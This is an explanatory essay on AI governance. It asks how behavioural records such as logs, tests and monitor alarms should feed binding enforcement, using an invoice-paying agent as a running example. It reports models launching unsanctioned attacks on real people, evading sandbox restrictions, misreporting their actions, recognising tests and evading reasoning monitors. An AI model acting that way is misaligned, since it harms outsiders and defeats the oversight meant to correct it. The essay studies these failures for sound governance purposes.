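# Behavioural evidence and enforcement in AI governance: when should monitoring lead to binding decisions?

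## What separates recording an AI system's behaviour from enforcing rules on it?

AI governance covers the laws, company policies and technical controls that guide how AI systems are built and used. Much of it depends on evidence about how those systems behave. Developers (the companies that build AI systems), deployers (the organisations that use them) and regulators (the public bodies that supervise both) collect logs, test results, alarms and incident reports. Each of these is a *behavioural record*, a stored account of what a person or program observed an AI system do in tests or in use.

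*Enforcement* is a binding decision about an AI system, such as blocking an action, cutting permissions, suspending a permit, ordering a fix or imposing a penalty. Recording the system's behaviour does not by itself change what the system may do next. Governance schemes differ a great deal in how tightly they connect the two. Under some, a company publishes its records and leaves readers to draw conclusions, while under others, a rule sets in advance which result will lead to a system losing its permission. Which works better depends on how good the records are and who bears the consequences when they are wrong.

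### A payment of 86,400

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (a system, now usually a language model, that acts through software tools) to pay supplier invoices. The agent opens invoices, compares them with purchase orders and sends the money. The company lets it pay any invoice up to a set limit without asking anyone. The agent then pays an invoice for 86,400, and a *monitor* (a program or person that examines behaviour and reports possible violations) reports the payment as over the limit.

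Agents like this exist, but companies trust them to different degrees. In 2026 Visa announced a pilot in which agents start and complete business invoice payments without human authentication, as Smith reported in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*. An agent at Coupa, which sells purchasing software, prepared 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks, but a human or a separate system had to approve the release of the money, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. Other financial technology firms issue company cards to agents and let the customer set spending limits and restrict merchants, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card*.

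Coupa's agent could presumably send the money as easily as it prepares the batch, but it lacks the *authority* to do so. Authority is what an AI system may currently do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, treats authority as something that can shrink when the evidence behind it weakens and recover when new evidence arrives, up to a ceiling the owner sets. An agent's authority can therefore change without any change in the agent.

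### From event to consequence

Four steps lie between the payment and any consequence: observation, assessment, decision and enforcement.

Observation records what happened. A payment system, for example, logs the amount, the supplier, the time and the agent's identity. Even a complete and accurate log is not enough to determine whether the agent broke a rule.

Assessment determines what a recorded event means under the rule in force. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tests AI agents on simulated office tasks. In one task, a supervisor asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice elsewhere in the company's files lowers it to 50,000. In one version of the task, the notice has already taken effect, so the payment is over the limit. In the other, the same request is allowed because the notice takes effect later. A monitor that applied the lower limit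 without checking the date would flag a proper payment, while one that used only the standing limit would miss a real breach.

In *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, a paper on AI agents in software and hardware engineering, Koch (2026) summarises the distinction as "observation is not admission". An authentic trace of an agent's actions can still fail to establish the claim it is used to support. For example, a real test result may belong to an earlier version of the product, or a genuine approval may cover a different action.

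Agents that must make this assessment themselves before acting err in both directions. In Zhao and Lin's tests, the model GPT 6 Astra took a prohibited action in fewer than 1% of the runs that called for restraint, but left almost 16% of the legitimate tasks unfinished. Across six models, agents carried out a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the files clearly showed that permission had been refused, and in 10.3% when the researchers had removed the deciding evidence. Most of that gap came from four privacy tasks, so it may not hold for payments. It is still a reason to ask how any assessor, human or machine, handles an incomplete file.

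Suppose the finance department concludes that the agent did exceed its limit. The company must still decide whether to let the matter pass, lower the limit, require a human signature on large invoices or switch the agent off. Managers who agree about the breach may still disagree about the remedy, because the choice depends on information that the payment log does not contain, such as whether the supplier was genuine, whether the agent could have found the notice, and what a week of unpaid invoices would cost.

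Enforcement puts the decision into effect, and it can lag or fail. Shajari cites a case from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security. A procurement agent obtains authorisation for a purchase, and the user's spending limit then falls, but the purchase still goes through on the old authorisation because the software has not yet applied the owner's decision. Enforcement also lagged at OpenAI, one of the largest developers, in September 2026, when a research model in training got around a restriction meant to keep it off the internet. The monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, as Mint reported in *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

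### Who performs the steps

In the purchasing example, one company, the deployer, does all the work, but other arrangements split it. The European Union's AI Act gives a large part of it to deployers of high-risk systems, the category that carries the law's heaviest duties. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* says they must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell the provider and the regulator when they have reason to think it presents a risk. These requirements take full effect on 2 December 2027, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

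Outside auditors can usually observe and assess, but somebody else makes the decision. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it to the public. Eastern Eye reported in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* that the model completed an unsanctioned attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they measured the model's tendencies more than the risk from the finished product.

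The assessor's independence from what it assesses matters. Koch ranks assessors in five classes. The lowest is an agent that reviews its own work in the same session. The next three, in ascending order, are a fresh session, a separate reviewing role, and a reviewer who cannot alter the work or the criteria. The highest is a qualified person or team outside the organisational line. Using a second AI model, or the same one with a different prompt, is not enough by itself to reach the top two classes. If a purchasing agent clears its own payments, the record it produces is weak.

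### Three ways to use a record

In an *assurance-only design*, people publish or share records so that others can judge the system, but no rule attaches a consequence to those records. The purchasing company might send its alarm log to its clients and insurer every quarter. The clients may then leave and the insurer may raise its premium, but neither has to.

In an *advisory design*, records go to someone with the power to act, who decides how much weight to give them. The alarm goes to the finance director, who can cut the limit or conclude that the monitor misread the notice.

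A *binding design* removes some of that freedom, because a rule fixed in advance determines what follows from a given record. The rule can be a precondition or a trigger. A *precondition* grants permission only once favourable evidence exists. For example, the company raises the agent's limit to 100,000 after three months without a confirmed breach. A *trigger* removes or narrows a permission when unfavourable evidence appears. For example, one confirmed breach sends every invoice above 10,000 to a human. A trigger can also be mild. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a procurement agent whose dealings with new suppliers, over a quarter, keep approaching the limits on confidential information or yield unusually thin margins. The system responds by lowering the value that the agent may commit on its own or by requiring human review for new suppliers. A *graded response* is a series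 of such measures, from mild and reversible to severe, each matched to the strength of the evidence.

Real rules often mix these designs. Article 26 is a trigger because it obliges a deployer that has reason to see a risk to suspend use of the system. But the deployer judges whether it has such a reason, so the binding consequence depends on a discretionary assessment. Many firms have not worked out how they would make that judgement. A contributor to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, reports that when they ask companies for their suspension threshold or escalation path, "the room often goes quiet". Such a firm may keep excellent logs but have no process for using them to decide whether to suspend a system.

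### How errors harm each design

No monitor is perfect, and three quantities describe how errors affect its results. The *detection rate* is the share of real violations that the monitor reports, such as the share of payments over the limit that raise an alarm. The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable behaviour that the monitor reports as a violation, such as the share of proper payments that raise an alarm. The *base rate* is the share of everything the monitor examines that is a real violation. The false alarm rate differs from the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on the base rate. When violations are very rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor seldom errs.

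In an assurance-only design, a mistaken record misleads its readers, who may discount it or check it against other sources. In an advisory design, the person in charge may catch the mistake, but may also dismiss a correct alarm. In a binding design, the mistake directly affects what the agent is permitted to do. A faulty precondition withholds a permission the agent deserved or grants one it did not. A company that wrongly keeps its agent at a low limit loses some convenience, but it has not come to depend on the higher limit. A faulty trigger removes a permission people already rely on, or fails to remove it when it should. By the time a permission is wrongly removed, the company may have moved its accounts staff to other work and still have suppliers to pay.

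American law drew much the same line in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v. Burson* (1971). A five-year-old girl had ridden her bicycle into the side of an uninsured clergyman's car, and her parents claimed $5,000. Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver in an accident who could not post security for the claim, and its hearing refused to consider who was at fault. The Court accepted that Georgia could have made insurance a precondition for every licence, but it would not let an accident trigger suspension without an inquiry into liability. Once a state has issued licences, "their continued possession may become essential in the pursuit of a livelihood", so Georgia first had to determine whether there was a reasonable possibility of a judgment against the driver. The ruling rested partly on Georgia's own scheme, which made liability matter elsewhere. Georgia had gone from an observation,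 the accident report, to enforcement without the assessment on which its scheme depended.

Federal agencies work under a similar rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, in the National Archives' text, requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The exceptions are wilful conduct and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. A regulator trying to stop a dangerous AI system quickly would probably rely on the safety exception. The licence holder for an AI product would ordinarily be a company. The purchasing agent has no such protection against its owner, though the owner has practical reasons to want an assessment before stopping the agent from paying bills.

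### The same choice at three scales

When a single AI agent makes a payment, the company can review it afterwards or require it to pass a check before the money moves. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, simulated a procurement agent under both arrangements. With error-free checks before and during each action, the agent never violated the firm limits. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks, violations increased roughly in proportion. If every payment must first pass a check, the company's work shifts from catching bad payments to writing and running the check correctly.

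At the scale of a product, regulators decide whether a company may keep selling an AI system. *Article 79* of the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, sets out binding, graduated steps for national authorities. An authority with sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk must evaluate it. If the system does not comply with the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act adequately, the authority must itself restrict, prohibit, withdraw or recall the product.

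The largest decisions concern whether to release a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its time. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Mint, OpenAI held the model back because in internal tests it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and misreported what it had done, and the company's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI ran those tests, set the bar and made the decision itself. Two months later Anthropic paused the general release of its new frontier models, also by its own choice, according to Scripps News's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

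Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to divide that work. Under his proposal, companies would assess their models' risks, government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, or even training, if they judged the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He would also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The thresholds would act as a precondition, because developers would have to produce favourable evidence first. The regulators' power to block leaves more to judgement and is closer to the advisory design.

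## What can a behavioural record establish?

Preconditions depend on favourable evidence, which is harder to produce than unfavourable evidence. A single observation can prove that an AI system did something, but observation cannot prove that the system never will. A record can support a claim about how often the system does something if there were enough trials and they resembled later use.

### What a system did and what it can do

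In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents with open internet access on cybersecurity challenges when some of them acted against real people outside the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. These efforts failed, and AISI knows of no real harm, according to the technical report quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

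Logs are enough to establish that a model took the recorded actions, and therefore that it is able to take them. But a model's not doing something in a test does not establish that it is unable to, because it may have lacked the tools, met an obstacle or not tried.

AISI's follow-up study shows that a clean result can leave much unresolved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model has already failed several times at a cybersecurity challenge with a defined target. They switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

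| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason the model gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
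| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. This reasoning text is weaker evidence than the models' actions, because it may not reflect what drove their behaviour. Still, a record of no attacks could come from a model that is unwilling to attack or from one that would attack if it expected to succeed.

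### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with the same probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it completes all *n* without a violation is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

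*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

The bound is 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.01% after 30,000. If the invoice-paying agent handles 5,000 invoices a month, a record of 300 clean payments is consistent with up to 50 violations a month, and a record of 30,000 with up to one every two months. The company would need three million clean payments to lower the bound to one in a million. The same arithmetic limits what a minimum number of test miles can show about a self-driving car.

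The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty series of 300 trials would show no failures. It does not mean that the agent fails 1% of the time, since the true rate may be zero. Nor does it mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, which would require some estimate of the rate before the test.

The derivation also assumes that the monitor notices every violation. If its detection rate is *d*, the chance of a reported violation on each trial falls to *p* × *d*, and the bound rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). If the monitor catches half of all violations, 300 payments with no reported violations give a bound of 2%.

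The upper bound on a model's failure rate also depends on whether the runs are independent. Opus 5.5's 300 runs were 100 scenarios repeated three times each. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the repetitions add no information, and the bound is 3% instead of 1%. The right figure is probably between the two. Small differences between good records also mean little. Mythos 5.1 had one failure in 300 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 1.6% even if all the runs were independent. That is too close to Opus 5.5's figure to show that either model is safer.

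### Changed tasks and changed models

The rule of three applies only to trials like those in the test. An agent with 30,000 clean payments to familiar domestic suppliers has no record with foreign ones. Someone who forges invoices will look for the rare case in which the agent fails, so the failure rate in random trials is a poor guide to the rate under attack. Järviniemi and colleagues limit their findings to cybersecurity challenges and warn that models that did not attack because of practical obstacles might do so more often where attacking is easier.

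Results from one model also don't support conclusions about a new one. GPT-5.5 attempted no attacks in 500 runs, which puts its rate of attempted attacks below about 3% even if those runs count as only 100 independent trials. The later GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, so the old bound would have badly underestimated both. Among Anthropic's models the rate fell, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

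Anthropic found similar differences between models when it replayed the July incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

New instructions, tools or permissions can also change how an agent behaves, even if the underlying model stays the same. If a company gives its purchasing agent access to email, for instance, the agent can misbehave in ways that the old payment log never covered.

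### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves differently as a result, running more trials does not fix the problem. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Then only 30 of 300 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 1% to 10%. If it recognises every test, the runs cannot bound that rate.

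Järviniemi and colleagues measured awareness in two ways. They searched each model's reasoning text for suspicions that the task was a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as its developers and users intend), and they asked the models afterwards what the task was for. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion in only 2% of runs but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked. Anthropic's later models, which attacked rarely or never, were much more aware. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the later models were better aligned, better at spotting the test, or both.

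A model can also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is testing its alignment. A test can then overstate how often it would attack real targets, because it may be attacking only targets it believes are imaginary. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret.

That is not a good reason to dismiss such attacks. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. AISI's researchers later recreated the moment before the attack, using simulated tools, and edited the notes the model had inherited from its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and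 was out of scope. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it did so in three of 25 runs.

An interview with a model is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation.

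OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. An unchanged score is weaker evidence of good conduct when the model is more aware of being tested. Researchers detect this awareness partly by reading a model's reasoning, so a model that evades such reading may be more aware than it appears.

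thezvi concludes from the similar scores that developers are losing ground. That may be right, but signs of awareness do not by themselves show that awareness changed the results. To find out, researchers would have to compare the model's behaviour in tests that it recognises with its behaviour in otherwise similar tests that it does not.

Evaluation awareness undermines preconditions more than triggers. A precondition relies on good behaviour, which a model may display only because it recognises the test. The bad behaviour that a trigger relies on has still occurred, even if the model suspected a test.

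### Can behaviour rule out a hidden property?

The hardest claims to establish are about properties a model might conceal, such as a goal it pursues only when nobody is checking. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that behavioural tests cannot support such claims, however well evaluators run them. A model that hides a property during testing leaves the same record as one that lacks it.

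One view is that behavioural evidence is enough to set bounds on bias and robustness and to show that a capability is present, but not to show that hidden objectives or deception are absent. On this view, those claims require *mechanistic evidence*, which comes from the computations inside the model.

They call a safety claim *fragile assurance* if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not support it. A fragile claim may still be true. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no cases. That result is solid evidence about how the models behaved in those tests, but a claim that they would never sabotage research would be fragile. UK AISI acknowledges this limit,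 because models may behave differently when they recognise an evaluation and it tests only a limited number of scenarios.

To show how far governance relies on fragile claims, Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 17 laws, codes and guidelines issued after 2019, along with four other instruments for comparison. For each, they asked how much access to a model the required evidence depends on, and how much outside evaluators routinely get. They call the shortfall the *audit gap*. Access ranges from questioning the model, to reading its documentation, to examining its internal workings.

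They rated three entries as not currently verifiable by independent parties: a group of articles in the EU AI Act, California's SB-53 (a 2025 law on frontier models) and its vetoed predecessor, SB-1047. They rated sixteen as partly verifiable and gave no rating to a United Nations resolution. No instrument was verifiable on all its claims. Singapore did best because its AI Verify toolkit mostly tests specific properties, such as bias and robustness, that outsiders can check from behaviour.

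The review is less well supported than the logical argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts, and they read some of the demands into the law. By their account, SB-53 explicitly requires developers to report on how they assess catastrophic risk and to disclose critical incidents within 15 days. They infer that a meaningful report would have to establish that a model has no hidden objectives. They acknowledge that a developer can comply without doing so, and that many instruments deliberately regulate process (documentation, testing and incident reporting) because nobody can verify the outcome. The word "demands" in their title is therefore too strong for at least some of these laws.

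The logical argument holds in full only if the model conceals the property perfectly. Suppose instead that a hidden property would appear in one test out of a hundred. A model with the property would pass 300 independent tests about 5% of the time, while a model without it would always pass. A clean record would then cut the odds of a hidden property about twentyfold, so an initial suspicion of 10% would fall to about 0.5%. But nobody knows how often a hidden property would appear, and a model that recognises tests could bring that rate close to zero. A clean record is therefore some evidence of absence, but of unknown strength. It cannot verify absence, so the conclusion that Seth and Sankarapu need still holds.

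They consider the objection that aviation and medical-device regulators get by with tests and probabilistic bounds. They reply that engineers know comparatively well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions those products face. Frontier AI has no comparable limits yet.

Researchers who design controls to limit the damage a model can do, whether or not it has bad goals, raise another objection. Seth and Sankarapu reply that the laws often require findings about the model itself, which such controls do not provide. That may matter to a regulator, but a deployer often needs to know only how much damage the model can do. If a human must sign every payment above 10,000, the company needs less reassurance about the agent's hidden goals.

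Mechanistic evidence also has problems. In one experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity and caught 95–99% of deceptive responses, with a false alarm rate of 1%. But outside evaluators usually lack the necessary access, and a developer could train a model to evade the classifier. Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial that would combine three kinds of internal evidence, with minimum thresholds that the developer could not lower. If outsiders cannot reproduce the results, they recommend that governments ask developers to substantiate narrower safety claims.

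Their legal proposal is more modest than their title suggests. They want legal texts to state what behavioural tests, documentation and adversarial testing can establish, and to set different standards of proof for bounded capabilities and for hidden properties. They accept that behavioural evidence is often adequate for moderate risks that evaluators can break into testable parts, such as narrow capability limits, demographic bias and specified kinds of robustness. Under their argument, a company could still cut an agent's spending limit after a confirmed breach. The argument counts mainly against a precondition that would let a developer treat passed tests as proof that a model has no hidden aims.

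### Errors in the record itself

Even a modest claim fails if the record is wrong, and incomplete rules are a common cause. Suppose the purchasing agent has a limit of 50,000 and pays a supplier 86,400 in two instalments of 43,200. If the rule covers only single payments, the monitor reports nothing. The log is accurate and the monitor works, but the company needed a rule that also covered payments split into instalments.

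An event can happen without appearing in the record, or appear there late. Suppose a large payment needs a manager's approval and the monitor finds none. The manager may never have approved it, or the approval system may have been offline. Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, proposes that monitors distinguish these cases. An expected event is "unobserved" if the relevant sources were working but recorded nothing, though it may still have happened. It is "unknown" if a source failed or its condition is unclear, and "violated" only if there is positive evidence of a breach, such as a recorded refusal. An entry that arrives late can change the classification, but the monitor keeps the earlier finding on file.

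The distinction matters most when monitoring leads to binding decisions. A rule that treats every unknown as a breach penalises the agent for outages that someone else caused, but if the rule ignores unknowns, anyone with something to hide has a reason to cause an outage.

To measure how much is missing from a log, a company needs to know what the log should contain. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) defines coverage as the share of expected events that have a validated record. If the company's bank statement lists 200 payments and the agent's log matches 190 of them, coverage is 95%. If the company takes its list of expected payments from the log itself, it will calculate 100% coverage and overlook the 10 missing payments.

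Even full coverage of a logged system does not capture actions outside it. UK AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and then investigated the agents. The team found the problem by watching network traffic, which is separate from the agents' own accounts of their work.

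The party that a record describes often also controls it. After four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for others. Its model Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found the four known incidents but no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but there were only four, and known incidents may be the easiest to find.

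Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's regular offline monitor would probably have missed the misconduct in one of those incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. This does not suggest that Anthropic concealed anything, but when a company holds the transcripts and runs the search, outsiders have to trust it on both. For the July incident, AISI has given its transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for review.

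Cryptography solves only part of this problem. A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different one. If someone deposits a record's hash with an outside timestamping service, anyone can later confirm that the record existed by that date and that nobody has altered it since. This makes it much harder to rewrite the record unnoticed after an incident. A digital signature ties a record to the holder of a particular key.

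A signature does not show that a log is true or complete. If the purchasing agent writes "supplier verified" without checking the supplier, the signature preserves a false statement. If the agent never logs a payment, there is no entry to sign. As Brömme points out, an operator can also deposit only the harmless records. To test whether a signed log is true and complete, the company has to check it against something the agent does not control, such as the bank's list of payments or a phone call to the supplier.

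## How do software systems keep monitoring apart from permission?

Even if the purchasing company can trust its log, it still has to decide how the log should affect the software that releases payments. It could connect the monitor directly to that software, so that every alarm stops the agent. Or it could use separate components for monitoring and permission, with a written policy for how alarms affect permission. The company could then change its payment rules, including its response to alarms, without altering the monitor, and vice versa.

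### Three older standards

This kind of separation is much older than AI agents. The United Nations telecommunications agency's summary of XACML, a language for writing access rules, divides access control into deciding whether to allow a request and enforcing that decision (ITU, 2006). The latest version is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0* (2013), from the standards consortium OASIS. Under XACML, a *policy enforcement point* intercepts each request and sends it to a *policy decision point* for a ruling. The decision point evaluates the request against the stored policies (TechTarget, *XACML (Extensible Access Control Markup Language)*).

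For the purchasing agent, the enforcement point would sit between the agent and the bank. Policies can refer to attributes of the requester and of the thing requested, so a monitor's finding can be added as another attribute. The finding has no effect unless someone has written a policy that refers to it.

A second standard, *Security Event Token (SET)* (Hunt, Jones and colleagues, 2018), also known as RFC 8417, defines a message format for one online service to tell another that something has happened to an account. It states that "security events are not commands issued between parties". The receiver checks and interprets the message, then decides what action to take, if any. One example message reports a password reset and a count of five reset attempts. One receiver might infer a growing risk and end the user's open sessions, while another might do nothing. The standard also advises against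 giving these messages an expiry date, because, unlike permissions, they describe events that have already happened.

*Remote attestation* lets one computer show another what software it is running. RFC 9334, a 2023 document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides the work among three roles. An attester, such as an employee's laptop, produces evidence about its own software. A verifier checks the evidence, for example by comparing software hashes with those of approved versions, and issues a result. A relying party, such as the company's network, uses that result to decide what the laptop may do. The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy, so the network can turn away a laptop that passed the verifier's check.

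Attestation can show that an agent is running the model the company tested, but not that the model will behave well. None of these standards specifies how much an AI agent's test results should affect its spending limit.

### From an observation to a spending limit

Shajari's framework addresses that question. It treats an agent's authority as the result of a calculation, which software repeats whenever something relevant changes.

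The calculation starts with raw observations, such as the purchasing agent's payments and tool calls. Monitors, testers and human reviewers turn these into *candidate evidence*, which can be an alarm, a test result or a written assessment. The monitors, testers and reviewers cannot grant or withdraw authority.

Candidate evidence then has to pass two tests. It is *valid* if it is authentic and has not expired. It is *applicable* if the agent and its surroundings still meet the conditions under which the evidence was meant to hold. If *X* is the current state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*, the evidence that counts is

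*E*\* = { *e* : Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*) }

Evidence in *E*\* can support *claims*, such as "this agent uses its payment tools reliably". A profile written for the field, here purchasing, sets out what support each claim needs. Koch also lets each source of evidence establish only the kinds of property on an approved list, so a software test cannot establish that a human gave approval. One passing result cannot hide a failure on the same claim.

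A policy finally converts the supported claims into authority:

*A* = *F*(*A*max, *X*, *E*\*, *C*, *P*), where *A* never exceeds *A*max

Here *C* is the set of supported claims, *P* is the policy and *A*max is the ceiling the owner has set. Authority includes the permitted actions, their maximum value, whether they need human approval and whether the agent works with real money. If a claim about payment tools loses its support, the policy can lower the payment limit and still let the agent match invoices with purchase orders.

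An alarm can therefore leave authority unchanged because the evidence does not apply, because it is too weak to change a claim, or because the policy attaches no consequence to that claim. Shajari suggests that an isolated minor anomaly might lead only to an investigation, while one severe and credible observation could justify immediate action.

### Why valid evidence can stop applying

Suppose the company tests its agent, gets a good result and then installs a new model. The test report is still genuine and has no known errors, but it describes a system the company no longer uses. In Shajari's terms, it is valid but not applicable. That is enough for the company to reduce the agent's authority, without first showing that the new model is worse.

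The UK AI Security Institute's simulations support that caution, since GPT-5.5's clean record was a poor guide to the OpenAI models that followed it.

The same reasoning applies to the software around the model, including its memory, its learned skills and the rules that route its work, which some agents can rewrite themselves. The new version may be more capable, but under Shajari's framework that does not give it more authority. The owner can restrict the agent to a test environment until new evidence arrives, keep only the permissions whose evidence still applies, or keep all of them if the old evidence explicitly covered that kind of change.

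Evidence of an agent's past behaviour can also stop applying when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. For example, an agent that performed well in calm markets has no comparable record for a crash.

A strict test of applicability can take a long time to meet. At 5,000 invoices a month, the purchasing agent needs six months to build a record of 30,000 clean payments. If the company changes the model every three months, no version will ever have such a record, and the company will be tempted to define applicability loosely so that old evidence carries over. Shajari's framework requires someone to write the condition down, which makes that choice visible, but it does not determine how loose the condition should be.

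### An order approved under version 41

Authority can also change after the system approves an action but before the action takes effect. In Shajari's example, the system approves a trading agent's order under version 41 of the agent's authority, and the order waits in a queue. Before another program sends the order to the broker, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. The system recalculates the agent's authority and labels the result version 42.

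The queued order still carries the number 41. Before the order reaches the broker, an enforcement point compares the two numbers and refuses the order because they differ. If the policy allows another attempt, the system assesses the order from the beginning under version 42.

In this example, the same policy granted less authority because the evidence had changed. A system that rechecked orders only after a rule change would have let the order through.

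The version number is only a counter, so version 42 can give the agent more or less authority than version 41. Because one counter covers all of an agent's authority, any change means the check requires fresh approval even for a small order well within the new limit or an order unrelated to the part that changed.

The counter can also miss a problem with a single order. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and the compliance department has given an $8,000 order the clearance it needs. If the department withdraws that clearance, the agent's general authority and its version number stay the same. Shajari proposes a second number for such cases, but the prototype does not include it.

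The timing of the check also matters. A check when the agent submits the order cannot catch a change in authority made while the order is queued. A check just before the order is sent leaves less time for a change, but authority could still change before the broker accepts the order. To catch every change up to that point, the broker would have to compare version numbers as part of accepting the order. Once an outside broker has irrevocably accepted the order, a new version number cannot stop it.

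### What Shajari tested

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and connected it to a simulated broker. In the main test, the policy at first let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000, below the owner's ceiling of $30,000. Shajari then switched the simulated market to conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered, so the evidence was still valid but no longer applied. The agent could no longer place live orders and could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, subject to human approval. When the market returned to normal, the system restored the agent's authority under a new version number.

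A second test applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious policy again limited the agent to practice orders of up to $1,000, while the more tolerant one let it continue live trading with a limit of $5,000. This is the clearest demonstration that the prototype keeps evidence separate from permission.

As a control, Shajari changed a dashboard's colour theme, which left the agent's authority and version number unchanged. In a test of outdated approvals using versions 1 and 2, the local gateway rejected the old order, and the simulated broker never received it.

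The tests covered only trading. They show that the program follows its design when somebody supplies the right inputs, but they do not measure whether any monitor would have detected the change in the market or how often it would have raised a false alarm. Shajari describes how the framework would cut an agent's authority for its own misconduct, but did not test this part, which is the closest to a behavioural record.

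The calculation also leaves the old authority in force if no monitor detects a change, and the version number still looks current. Valid, applicable evidence can still mislead, because an agent that recognises tests may behave differently in use. Shajari acknowledges that the framework does not model this.

### Checking an action against its history

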